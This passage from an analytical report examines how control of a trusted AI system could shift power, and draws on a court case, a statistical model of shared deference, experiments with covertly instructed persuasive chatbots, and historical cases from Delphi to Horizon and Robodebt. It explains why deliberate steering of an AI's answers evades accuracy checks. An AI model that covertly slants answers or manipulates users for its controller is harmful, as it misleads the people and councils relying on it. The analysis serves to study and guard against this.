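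The law covers people who "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took the word to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something. CCIA, a trade body that supported Anthropic in the case, objects that this reading treats open contract terms like sabotage. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, also thought the law was about deceptive and subversive acts.

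Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in its contracts, so the ruling is not evidence that the company steered anything. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had ruled against a parallel designation under a different law. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the court called the government's record "slim". ABC News quotes Judge Rita Lin's finding that the government had no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

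The appeals court recognised that whoever trains a system keeps some power over the people who use it. But the department could escape this power by ordering its staff to remove Claude within 180 days and buying from another supplier. A small town would find that much harder. Henderson also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label. Some of the company's control would then pass to the government.

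### Why steering is hard to notice

Suppose the town's system answers 1,000 questions a year and gets 950 of them right. The supplier picks 20 questions and makes the system give wrong answers that suit the supplier. About 19 of those 20 answers would otherwise have been right, so the system now gets 931 right, and its accuracy falls from 95% to 93.1%.

Few councils would notice if the system's score fell by 1.9 percentage points. If councillors tested it on 1,000 new questions every year, luck alone would typically change the score by about one percentage point, and by the usual statistical standard they would miss a fall of 1.9 points more often than not. Even if they detected the fall, they might blame a bad update.

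The steering is much easier to see for someone who checks only the questions in which the supplier has a stake. If there are only 40 of these, the system would normally get 38 right. After the steering it gets 19 right, so its accuracy on them drops from 95% to under 50%. It is hard, though, to know which 40 to check. Anyone would think of the supplier's own contract, but few people would suspect the forecast of library visits, even if the supplier also sells software for outsourced libraries.

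This example favours the councillors by assuming that somebody eventually learns the right answers. If the supplier steered only the discount rate for the bypass, the system's measured accuracy would stay at exactly 95%.

An observer who finds a slanted answer also has to show that it was deliberate. Deliberate bias and an honest mistake can look identical, and only the company can see the training data and internal messages needed to tell them apart. In the Grok cases, the public mostly had to rely on xAI's explanations.

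Unlike secret lobbying, steering has to show up in the system's answers. Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders can look for it by asking a public chatbot the same questions repeatedly and watching for political changes. Outsiders can't do this with a system that only the council can use.

### How shared deference adds up

A few steered answers matter more when many people accept them, because those people then share the same mistakes instead of making separate ones that can cancel out. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out how this canceling helps groups in the eighteenth century. If 1,001 residents vote on a question with a right answer, and each has a 55% chance of being right independently of the others, the majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time.

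Now suppose that 300 of the town's 1,001 residents stop judging for themselves and follow the same AI system, which is right 90% of the time. Each of the 300 now votes correctly much more often. But when the AI is wrong, the majority can be right only if at least 501 of the other 701 residents vote correctly, and on average only about 386 do. The majority will therefore follow the AI almost every time and be right 90% of the time instead of 99.9%, which makes the town more than a hundred times as likely to get the answer wrong.

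| Voters who follow the AI | Chance the majority is right when the AI is wrong | Chance the majority is right overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 93% | 99.3% |
| 91 | 50% | 95% |
| 150 | 1% | 90% |
| 300 | Almost 0% | 90% |

If about 91 of the 1,001 voters (9%) follow the AI, the vote has an even chance of going wrong when the AI is wrong. The other 910 voters then cast an average of 500.5 correct votes, which is half of the total. A controller who can decide when the AI is wrong could therefore overturn the majority's judgement by persuading far fewer than half the voters.

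The result depends heavily on the 55%. If a question is so misleading that each resident has only a 45% chance of being right, the majority will almost always be wrong. Three hundred followers of the same AI would then raise the majority's chance of being right from almost zero to 90%. The town would be much better off, but it would also give the decision to whoever controls the AI. The 99.9% is too optimistic for any real town, because residents read the same newspaper and talk to one another, so they already share some mistakes.

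Many public questions have no agreed right answer. For these, the British geneticist Lionel Penrose worked out in 1946 how much influence a united group has among people who are evenly divided. If *b* people vote together and *n* others each toss a coin, the group gets its way with a probability of about:

Φ(*b*/√*n*)

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution, which turns a distance from the average into a probability. The coin-tossers' votes partly cancel out, so one side usually leads by only about √*n* votes, and the group has to outweigh that lead. Among 10,000 coin-tossers, a group of 100 wins about 84% of the time and a group of 200 about 98%. Among a million, a group only 0.1% as large (1,000 people) also wins about 84% of the time.

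The formula is fairly accurate even for the AI system with three votes on a council of nine. It gives 84%, and the exact figure is 83% if half of the ties count as wins.

But real voters don't decide by tossing coins. If the million others lean 52 to 48 against the group, they have a lead of about 40,000 votes, and a group of 2,000 will make no difference. Voters also change their minds together, for example after a scandal or a tax rise. If such events typically shift the lead by 40,000 votes in either direction, and neither side is ahead on average, a group of 2,000 would win about 52% of the time, compared with 98% when the others toss coins. It would take a group of 40,000 to win 84% of the time.

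Forty thousand voters is still only 4% of a million, so a popular chatbot might have enough users. But its controller would have to get all of them to vote the same way. Many would have voted that way anyway, and others would ignore the advice. So Penrose's figures fit a committee whose members decide separately better than they fit a national election.

### Covert persuasion in ordinary use

Velez and colleagues tested whether someone who controls a chatbot could sway large numbers of people by giving it secret instructions. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The instructions allowed this at most once per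 conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The researchers chose universal basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up easily in conversations about money or work.

Other participants used an ordinary chatbot throughout. At the end, some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
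|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for the policy | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point change is not distinguishable from zero, because the researchers' margin of error runs from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 points in the right one.

Part of the explanation is that the covert chatbot seldom had a chance to argue. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the group still never saw it mentioned. The arguments had little effect even when they appeared. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings saw more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no more. A covert conversation contained a median of 54 words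 about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

This experiment is strong evidence against the fear that a company could change a country's opinions by slipping remarks into conversations about recipes and holidays. Its conditions, if anything, favored the persuader, since the researchers chose an easy subject and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. But they changed only the model's instructions, and a company could also train its model to be more persuasive or give it slanted sources.

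Even a small effect might decide a close vote. In the example with a million voters and typical shifts of 40,000, a chatbot that reached everyone and moved a net 1% of them would change the lead by 20,000 votes and raise its side's chance of winning from 50% to about 69%. If it reached only a tenth of the voters, the chance would be 52%. These estimates probably overstate the controller's influence, because the experiment pushed each person away from their own view, while a controller who wants everyone to support a policy can gain nothing from those who already do.

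The experiment is less informative about people who ask an AI system for an answer. The covert chatbot had to raise a subject its users had not come to discuss, whereas the council asks its system for a budget every year. In a smaller test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was secretly instructed to present social media either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight weeks of covert arguments. The effect was still 0.101 standard deviations three weeks later. The comparison is rough because the issues and timing differed, but hidden steering seems to work much better when the user is already discussing the subject.

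Few conversations with chatbots are about politics. About 0.51% of Americans' conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, according to figures that Velez and colleagues cite, and only about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. But a small share of conversations can still include many people who each ask only once. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) report in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* that 13% of eligible British voters used a chatbot to look for political information relevant to their vote in the 2024 election. Most people who had used chatbots for political information considered them accurate and politically neutral.

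The same researchers also found a limit to steering when people ask an AI for information. In an experiment with 1,711 people, some researched political issues with a version of GPT-4o instructed to persuade them of a randomly chosen view. Their beliefs changed no more than those of people who used the ordinary version. This result may differ from the 21-point change because these participants were researching particular claims rather than arguing about a policy, and because in half of the cases the instructions favoured what they already believed. The model is also from 2024, and newer ones may be more persuasive.

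Both experiments measured changes of opinion, but people can defer to a system without changing their opinions. A councillor can vote for the system's draft budget and keep the same views about libraries and roads. If the draft contains a slanted forecast, the slant still goes into the budget.

### Rivals, flattery and distrust

Competition should make steering expensive, because people who notice a slant can switch to a competitor. Users of the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased than other participants rated the ordinary one, and were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. However, they trusted it about as much and used it about as often during the eight weeks, when the researchers were paying them. A company might accept a small loss of goodwill to block a law that would cost it billions.

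Rival systems also divide the people who defer. Suppose the 300 followers split evenly between three AI systems, each independently right 90% of the time, and a controller makes one of them give the wrong answer. The majority of the 1,001 voters would still be right in about 83% of votes. If all 300 followed the steered system, the majority would almost never be right. But having three systems would make no difference if a government required all three suppliers to give the same wrong answer.

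Suppliers also compete by pleasing their users, and many people dislike an adviser that argues with them. Velez and colleagues generated replies to the opening messages of covert conversations, using both the covert and the openly persuasive instructions. A model that predicts which replies users will like scored the openly persuasive replies 0.41 standard deviations lower than the covert ones. A company that wants its chatbot to stay popular therefore has a reason not to let it argue too hard for anything.

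A chatbot that only tells people what they want to hear does not give its controller a united group. If the 300 followers each got their own opinion back, they would vote as they would have without the AI, and the majority would again be right 99.9% of the time.

A system can only flatter opinions that people already hold. Most councillors have no view on the right discount rate, so a system can please them by complimenting their prudence and still choose the rate that suits its supplier. It can also steer and flatter users at the same time when they want the same thing as its controller, such as closing a library.

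Distrust of AI companies might also protect people, though many trust a chatbot more than they trust its maker. Velez and colleagues cite research in which people found a chatbot less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. In their own experiment, however, the open conversation still moved people by 21 points, even though they recognised it as an attempt to persuade them far more readily than they recognised the covert one.

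All these limits are weaker for the council than for the public. A person who distrusts one chatbot can open another in seconds and compare the answers. The council has a contract with one supplier, sees one draft budget a year, and would need someone who understands budgets to notice that another system would have written a better draft.

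## Historical cases of oracles, experts and trusted computers

Rulers and courts relied on answers they could not check long before AI existed. In some of the best-known cases, whoever controlled the source of the answers got what they wanted. In others, officials only appeared to defer, or the public lost interest before any power shifted.

### The oracle at Delphi

Ancient Greek cities sent envoys to Delphi, where a priestess answered their questions on behalf of the god Apollo. In the late sixth century BC, the tyrant Hippias ruled Athens. The Alcmaeonids, an exiled Athenian family, wanted to remove him but lacked a strong enough army. Herodotus repeats an Athenian story in his *Histories* that they bribed the priestess to tell any Spartans who came to Delphi, on public or private business, to free Athens.

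The Spartans were close friends of Hippias's family, but they kept receiving the same command and eventually sent an army because the god's will "weighed with them more than the will of man". That army failed, but a second drove Hippias out in 510 BC.

If the story is true, the Spartans obeyed the oracle against their own wishes, and the Alcmaeonids needed to corrupt only one person to move the strongest army in Greece. The repetition probably helped, since envoys who came home with matching answers may have seemed to confirm one another, although every answer came from the same oracle. Bertrand Russell's *Power* retells a less flattering version from Aristotle. The temple had burned down in 548 BC, and the Alcmaeonids collected money across Greece to rebuild it. They allegedly used some of the money to bribe the priestess and made the rest conditional on the overthrow of Hippias.

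The Spartans eventually found out that the advice was false. According to Herodotus, they were angry that they had driven out their own friends and that the Athenians had shown no gratitude. They proposed to put Hippias back in power, but their allies refused to help, so they did not reverse the expulsion.

They also kept consulting Delphi. Sparta had two kings at a time, and in about 491 BC one of them, Cleomenes, wanted to get rid of the other, Demaratus. According to Herodotus, Cleomenes agreed to give the throne to Leotychides, an enemy of Demaratus from the same royal house, in return for support against the island of Aegina. Leotychides then claimed that Demaratus was not the previous king's son. The Spartans could not settle the question, so they asked the oracle. Cleomenes had already won over Cobon, an influential man at Delphi, who persuaded the priestess to answer that Demaratus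 was illegitimate.

When this plot came out too, Cobon went into exile and the priestess, Periallus, lost her position. Demaratus had already lost his throne and gone over to the Persians, and Leotychides remained king for years. Delphi could blame the scandal on two people, much as xAI blamed an employee for one of Grok's hidden instructions, and Greeks could go on trusting the god.

Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War* reports a similar accusation from later in the fifth century, that another Spartan king had bribed the priestess to tell each Spartan delegation to bring him home from exile. The Spartans brought him back in the nineteenth year of his exile.

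The stories may exaggerate how far Delphi decided policy. Herodotus wrote decades after the events, and Spartans who regretted an invasion had good reason to blame a corrupt priestess for it. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, attributed to Aristotle, says that the friendship between Hippias's family and Argos, Sparta's rival, mattered as much to the Spartans as the oracle did.

Joseph Fontenrose's *The Delphic Oracle* (1978) catalogues 535 responses attributed to the oracle but classes only 75 as historical, which roughly means that a writer alive at the time recorded them. Most of the 75 dealt with religious matters such as sacrifices. Robert Parker argued in a 1985 essay that Greek cities tended to consult oracles on choices they had already narrowed down, so that a god's answer could help them end an argument. If he is right, most consultations transferred little power. But the question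 about Demaratus was this kind of deadlock, and the oracle's answer was enough to remove him as king.

### The Sibylline Books

Rome's Sibylline Books were a collection of prophecies in Greek verse. In a legend translated on Diotima, a website about women in the ancient world, an old woman offered nine books to King Tarquin. He laughed at the price, so she burned six and then sold him the last three for the original price. A council of fifteen men consulted the books on public matters. The originals burned in 83 BC and the Senate collected replacements from other cities, so by the middle of the first century BC even people who believed the legend had reason to question whether the text was authentic.

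At that time Ptolemy XII, the exiled king of Egypt, was in Rome asking for help to regain his throne. According to Cassius Dio's *Roman History*, many of the envoys to Rome had died violently, and Ptolemy's money kept their surviving leader from speaking to the Senate. The Senate had agreed to restore the king and had given the task to Spinther, a provincial governor.

Early in 56 BC, lightning struck a statue of Jupiter, and the priests looked in the Sibylline Books for an explanation. They found a verse telling the Romans not to refuse friendship to a king of Egypt who asked for aid, but not to help him "with any great force". Cassius Dio writes that the senators were amazed at the coincidence and cancelled their earlier decisions on the advice of the tribune Gaius Cato.

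They then debated how to restore Ptolemy without an army. Some wanted to send Spinther, while others proposed sending Pompey, Rome's most famous general, with just two attendants. Ptolemy asked for Pompey. Cassius Dio says senators opposed this because they feared Pompey would become even more powerful, but they used his responsibility for the corn supply as their excuse.

The prophecy fitted the politics suspiciously well. In a letter that January, Cicero told Spinther that the Senate was upholding the religious objection out of ill will and resentment of the king's bribes, not religion. So the senators were probably using the verse as cover, as Albania's government used Diella. The verse was useful because nobody could openly reject it, and a senator who feared Pompey did not have to say so.

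The pretext held only until 55 BC, when Aulus Gabinius, the governor of Syria, marched an army into Egypt and restored Ptolemy, who had promised him an enormous sum. One Roman court acquitted Gabinius of treason, although another later convicted him of extortion. But the books were still worth controlling. In 44 BC a false rumour spread that one of their interpreters was about to tell the Senate that Julius Caesar, who already ruled Rome, must have the title of king.

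### The Technocracy movement

In late 1932, when about a quarter of American workers had no job, newspapers publicized the technocracy movement, which wanted engineers to run the economy. Its leader, Howard Scott, was directing a survey of North American energy and production from offices at Columbia University. The technocrats argued that machines had made the price system obsolete. They proposed replacing money with certificates based on energy and having technical experts manage production.

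The craze lasted a few months. Reporters discovered that Scott had inflated his engineering credentials, and other engineers disputed the survey's figures. In January 1933 he gave a rambling speech on national radio, and Columbia broke with his group within two weeks. The movement split into rival organisations as Franklin Roosevelt prepared to take office with his own programme.

Technocracy is the clearest example of a public claim to superior judgement that gave no power to the people making it. Millions heard that engineers could govern better than politicians, and some believed it, but no government department relied on Scott for anything. The historian William Akin, in *Technocracy and the American Dream* (1977), attributes much of the failure to the technocrats' lack of a political plan for bringing engineers to power.

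AI is entering government in the opposite order. The town's budget system was drafting budgets before anyone suggested that it should govern, and its supplier would have no reason to suggest it. When a movement announces that experts should rule, reporters can investigate it and voters can reject it.

### McNamara's analysts

Robert McNamara, a former president of the Ford Motor Company, became US defence secretary in 1961. Until then, the army, navy and air force had largely planned their own forces. McNamara brought in economists and mathematicians, many from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to compare weapons by cost and effectiveness regardless of which service wanted them. When they judged that missiles could do the proposed B-70 bomber's job for less money, he limited the bomber to a few prototypes, against the wishes of the air force and many in Congress.

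Senior officers thought combat experience gave them better judgement than calculations could. Alain Enthoven, who ran the systems analysis office and was in his early thirties, reportedly told one of them, "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." He had a point, because nobody had experience of fighting a nuclear war.

Although the analysts became influential, McNamara was the one who gained power, because he chose them, decided what they would study and could ignore their results. The law already allowed him to overrule the military services, but the analysis made this much easier, since officers who could not respond with calculations of their own tended to lose the argument. Someone who controls a trusted AI system could gain a similar advantage, except that McNamara was a legally appointed official and everybody knew the analysts worked for him.

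The services responded by hiring their own analysts. After McNamara left, Melvin Laird, who became defence secretary in 1969, gave the services back much of the initiative in planning. The systems analysis office lost influence but survived.

People often blame McNamara's faith in numbers for the American failure in Vietnam, where commanders counted enemy dead as a measure of progress. In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith replied that their office had little role in war strategy. They also described the office's 1967 analysis, which found that killing more enemy soldiers would not win the war because the enemy could control its losses by choosing when to fight. They were defending their own record, but it is useful to distinguish the two kinds of numbers, because commanders can inflate reports of their own success much more easily than figures that a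 rival office calculates.

### Central banks

Governments have also handed decisions to experts deliberately, with legal limits. The British government let the Bank of England set interest rates from 1997, and Parliament put the arrangement into law the following year. Ministers still choose the inflation target, now 2%. A nine-member Bank committee votes on the interest rate needed to meet it and publishes how each member voted. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must write an open letter explaining why. The Treasury can take back control in extreme economic circumstances, and Parliament can change the law at any time.

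The reason for this arrangement is partly the bankers' expertise and partly their incentives. Politicians may be tempted to cut interest rates before an election and leave the inflation for later. People expect this, so they demand higher wages and prices in advance. A minister who understood economics as well as the governor would still face the temptation. A reputation for better judgement therefore supports only part of the case for the arrangement, because it is not evidence of good incentives.

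Independent central banks have had fairly good results. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared wealthy countries in 1993 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation without clearly slower growth. The correlation may not be causal, since voters who particularly dislike inflation may both elect careful governments and support independent banks. The banks also make serious mistakes. British inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, far above what the Bank of England had forecast a year earlier. The Bank kept its power to set interest rates because that power came from Parliament and did not depend on a perfect record.

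Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in *Unelected Power* (2018) that elected politicians should delegate in this way only when they can state a clear objective, and should make major choices about values and the distribution of wealth themselves. Inflation suits this kind of delegation because statisticians measure it every month, but much of what a town council decides has no such measure.

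### Why officials turn to numbers

In these cases, people may have handed over decisions for reasons other than admiration for the expert. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that distrust of officials often leads them to adopt strict calculations. He wrote that "quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide."

His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. From 1936, American law allowed federal flood-control projects only if the benefits exceeded the costs. Railway companies, electricity companies and rival agencies attacked the Corps's figures, and it responded with increasingly detailed rules for calculating them. French state engineers also used economic calculations, but they belonged to a secure and respected elite, so they could rely more openly on their own judgement.

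Porter's account reverses part of the argument about AI. A council might adopt an AI budget system because residents distrust the councillors, even if nobody on the council thinks the system is wise. His account would also explain why Albania announced an AI minister for procurement, where people expected corruption, rather than for something like tourism.

But the account explains why officials adopt a calculation better than it explains who gains from it. Cost-benefit rules did restrain the Corps, which had to drop or redesign some projects, but they also left it room to estimate the benefits generously. Weak officials who adopted an AI system would give some of that discretion to its supplier.

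### The Post Office and Horizon

Horizon was an accounting system that Fujitsu, a Japanese technology company, supplied to Britain's Post Office from 1999. The people who ran local branches, known as sub-postmasters, had to repay any money Horizon showed as missing. Faults in the software made it report shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office could prosecute people without going through the police, and it used Horizon's figures as evidence.

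Courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 sub-postmasters between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, which reports the findings of a public inquiry. The inquiry also found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves as a result of the scandal. In the years before the Post Office introduced its Horizon software, an average of six sub-postmasters or staff were convicted each year, according to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage*. The convictions between 1999 and 2015 average about 60 a year, although they include cases that other authorities prosecuted.

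The law made these prosecutions easier. A 1984 act required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this rule in 1999 on the Law Commission's advice, and since 2000 courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up the presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

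The Post Office had supported the change, and in 1995 its lawyers told the Law Commission that the old rule was "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, says the Commission mistakenly based its recommendation on basic breath-testing devices. If so, the Commission carried its trust from one task to another, as Biswas's participants did.

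Even when a system is very accurate, the presumption can be badly wrong about the cases that reach court. Suppose 10,000 branches each balance their accounts once a month, and the software creates a false shortfall in one account in 2,000. The accounts are 99.95% reliable, but the system still produces 60 false shortfalls a year. If six sub-postmasters a year really steal, about 91% of the shortfalls that look like theft will be software errors. With 30 thieves, the share is still two-thirds. A prosecutor can truthfully say that the computer is nearly always right, but the jury needs to know how often it is right when it shows money missing.

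In theory, a sub-postmaster could challenge the presumption by showing that Horizon might have been faulty, and the Post Office would then have to prove that it was working. But the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records she needed. Seema Misra challenged Horizon at her trial in 2010, and her lawyers repeatedly asked for more information about it. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. Many others pleaded guilty to false accounting because they feared that a theft charge would send them to prison. Sub-postmasters also recalled helpline staff telling them that nobody else was having problems.

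People disagree about how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, the government blamed them on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. Some legal scholars agree that proper disclosure could have prevented the convictions even with the presumption unchanged. Both probably mattered, because the presumption meant the Post Office did not have to prove Horizon reliable, and defendants lacked the records they needed to challenge it.

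The Post Office gained power from the system's reputation. It could demand money that people did not owe and collect it by threatening prosecution. Nobody has shown that the Post Office or Fujitsu created false shortfalls on purpose, so this was not steering in the usual sense. The harm extended beyond those convicted. By October 2025, more than £1.2 billion in compensation had gone to 9,100 people, according to the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*.

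A group of 555 sub-postmasters defeated the Post Office's case in the High Court in December 2019, twenty years after Horizon was introduced. The judge found that software errors could cause shortfalls in branch accounts. Lord Beamish, a campaigner for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money on its defence (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). After a television drama about the scandal aired in January 2024, the government moved quickly to have Parliament overturn hundreds of convictions.

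Changing the presumption has taken much longer. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence in January 2025 and suggested that any reform cover evidence generated by AI, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. On 10 March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed in the Lords to abolish the presumption. Parallel Parliament records that she withdrew the proposal after the minister offered to deal with the problem through court rules. Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner, had pointed out that France, Germany and India are stricter about computer evidence and their criminal courts still function. Baroness Kidron called the government's plan a "quick fix".

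The main practical objection to abolition is that almost every criminal case now involves some computer evidence, and requiring proof in each one could cause long delays. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of such a requirement. The committee approved draft rules on evidence from computer systems, but only so that ministers could consult the peers who had spoken in the debate. The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026, made at the end of June, did not include them. The planned rules would in any case leave the presumption in place. Kidron had earlier answered the practical objection well when she asked how computer evidence could remain "above the law" if it was going to be so pervasive (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*).

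Institutions have also continued to defend the computer since the Horizon scandal. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, a faulty accounting program that some branches used before Horizon. In July 2026 Computer Weekly reported that the government was still slow to review about 100 benefit fraud prosecutions that the benefits department had brought against sub-postmasters with the Post Office's support.

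### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated method, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, averaged it over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported while claiming.

This works for someone who earns the same amount all year. But suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, reporting everything correctly. Her income for the year is A$26,000, so the system counts A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system will calculate that she received A$450 too much in each of those 13 fortnights, and she will appear to owe A$5,850.

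Officials had used averaging before, but staff usually checked the results. Robodebt removed most of this checking and left people to prove they did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people.

In July 2023, a Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging in this way was inconsistent with the law, but the proposal to Cabinet did not say that new legislation was needed. From 2017, members of a tribunal that hears appeals about benefits ruled that such debts had no legal basis. The tribunal did not publish rulings made at its lower level, and the department neither appealed to a higher level nor stopped the scheme. It backed down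 in November 2019, while Deanna Amato was challenging her debt in the Federal Court.

Robodebt is weaker evidence than its name suggests that people defer to computers they believe are superior. The method was simple arithmetic, its flaw was easy to explain, and some of the officials responsible had been told about it. They wanted to save money and had political reasons not to examine the method closely. But many recipients paid because they assumed the government's computer must be right or because they no longer had the records to prove it wrong.

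### Comparing the cases

| Case | Was the belief warranted? | Who controlled the source? | Who gained power? | What ended or limited it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | No | The priestess and people with influence over her | The Alcmaeonids, then Cleomenes | Exposure, after the decisions had taken effect |
| Sibylline Books | No | A council of fifteen | Pompey's opponents, briefly | A governor ignored the prophecy |
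| Technocracy | Mostly not | Howard Scott's group | Nobody | Press scrutiny and the break with Columbia |
| McNamara's analysts | Partly | The defence secretary | The defence secretary | Rival analysts and a new secretary |
| Bank of England | Largely | Its committee, within the government's target | The committee | Legal limits from the start |
| Horizon | For most accounts, but not for many shortfalls | The Post Office and Fujitsu | The Post Office | A group lawsuit |
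| Robodebt | No | The Australian government | The Australian government | A lawsuit |

In the cases of Delphi, Horizon and Robodebt, people depended on one source that outsiders could not easily check and that was risky to question. A Spartan had no obvious way to get a second opinion on Apollo's will, and a sub-postmaster had no separate record of her branch's transactions. Challenging the oracle meant defying a god, and sub-postmasters who challenged Horizon risked prison. McNamara's officers, by contrast, could hire their own analysts, and anyone can compare the Bank of England's forecasts with the inflation that follows.

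Trusting an official calculation does not usually end in scandal, but people remember cases like Horizon and Robodebt, and hardly anyone writes about a committee that trusted an accurate forecast. Studying only the remembered cases would therefore exaggerate how often such trust ends badly. Governments, for example, rely on statistics offices to measure inflation and then raise pensions by the result. Most pensioners could not check the figure, yet in most countries nobody seriously alleges that ministers have rigged it.

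Argentina's statistics office is the exception. The government took control of it in 2007, and it then reported inflation of roughly 8% a year while online supermarket prices were rising by more than 20%. Private economists published their own estimates, and the government fined some of them. Few people believed the official figures by then, but the government kept publishing them for years, and holders of bonds linked to official inflation received less than they should have. Whoever controls a discredited source can therefore still profit from it if a contract or law requires people to use it.

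Having only one source isn't enough to cause harm, since most countries have one statistics office and one central bank. Seven cases are too few to show which of the three features matters most, or how often deference goes wrong when all of them are present. Most of the harmful cases also don't fit the full argument about AI, because only the Delphi stories involve a trusted source that somebody deliberately steered. Those stories are the oldest and least certain.

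Horizon and Robodebt suggest an easier way to gain power from a trusted system than corrupting its answers. The people in charge only had to keep using a system that made mistakes in their favour and avoid finding out too much about those mistakes. The town's supplier could do the same if an unintentional error in its system made outsourcing look cheap.

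## Checks that could break the chain

The fifth premise is that elections, courts, the press and rival experts do not catch a controller who steers a trusted system. The historical cases only partly support it. Courts did stop Robodebt, but only after about four years, and they took about twenty to expose Horizon's faults. Other checks could work earlier. The argument needs every premise to hold, so a check can protect a town by making any one of them false, even if it never catches the supplier steering the system.

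### Showing where a system is weak

People might overrate a system less if they could see where it tends to go wrong. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested this with 272 Americans, who used details such as age and education to judge whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. Each participant made 40 judgements for money and learned after each one whether it was right. Most had help from an AI model that was right 80% of the time.

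| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| The answer and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
| The answer and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did clearly better than people working alone. They also beat the 80% anyone could have scored by always copying the AI, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes. The researchers trained a second model on the first one's errors to produce the figures for similar people, but a simple confidence score worked about as well.

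Both kinds of figure can mislead. The researchers picked wrong answers from the AI, half with a low figure and half with a high one. People who saw the figures were less likely than people who saw only the AI's answer to follow a wrong answer with a low figure, but more likely to follow one with a high figure. A supplier that slants a forecast can also make the system display 95% confidence in it.

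A system can also abstain, giving no advice when it is likely to be wrong. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how abstention changes people's response to the advice they still get. In their experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose, first alone and then after seeing the AI's advice. For about half of the participants, the AI gave no advice on two randomly chosen decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the AI's recommendation.

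Abstention raised acceptance from 38.2% to 53.3% among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills most highly. Among the rest, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, which could be due to chance. People's response to abstention depended on how skilled they thought they were, and their actual accuracy did not predict it.

The self-rated experts seem to have grown tired of constant advice. When the AI always advised them, the share of their wrong answers that they corrected on its advice fell from 56.7% to 41.4% during the experiment. When the AI could abstain, this share did not fall, and the experts found the tasks less mentally demanding. The researchers estimated that the lighter mental burden explained only about 2 points of the 15-point rise in acceptance.

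Abstention made the people most inclined to resist the AI more willing to follow it, so it is an unreliable check on deference. This was harmless in the experiment because the advice was always sound, but nobody tested what would happen with bad advice. A treasurer who had stopped reading the budget system's comments might start again if there were fewer of them. The supplier could then influence her by slanting the comments on a few items.

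### Deciding before seeing the advice

The experiments on AI advice suggested, but did not prove, that people are less likely to follow wrong advice if they answer first. Even if answering first helps, it is weak protection by itself. Wolczynski's less confident participants had all answered first, yet without abstention they still switched to the AI's recommendation 73% of the time, sometimes from an answer that was just as good.

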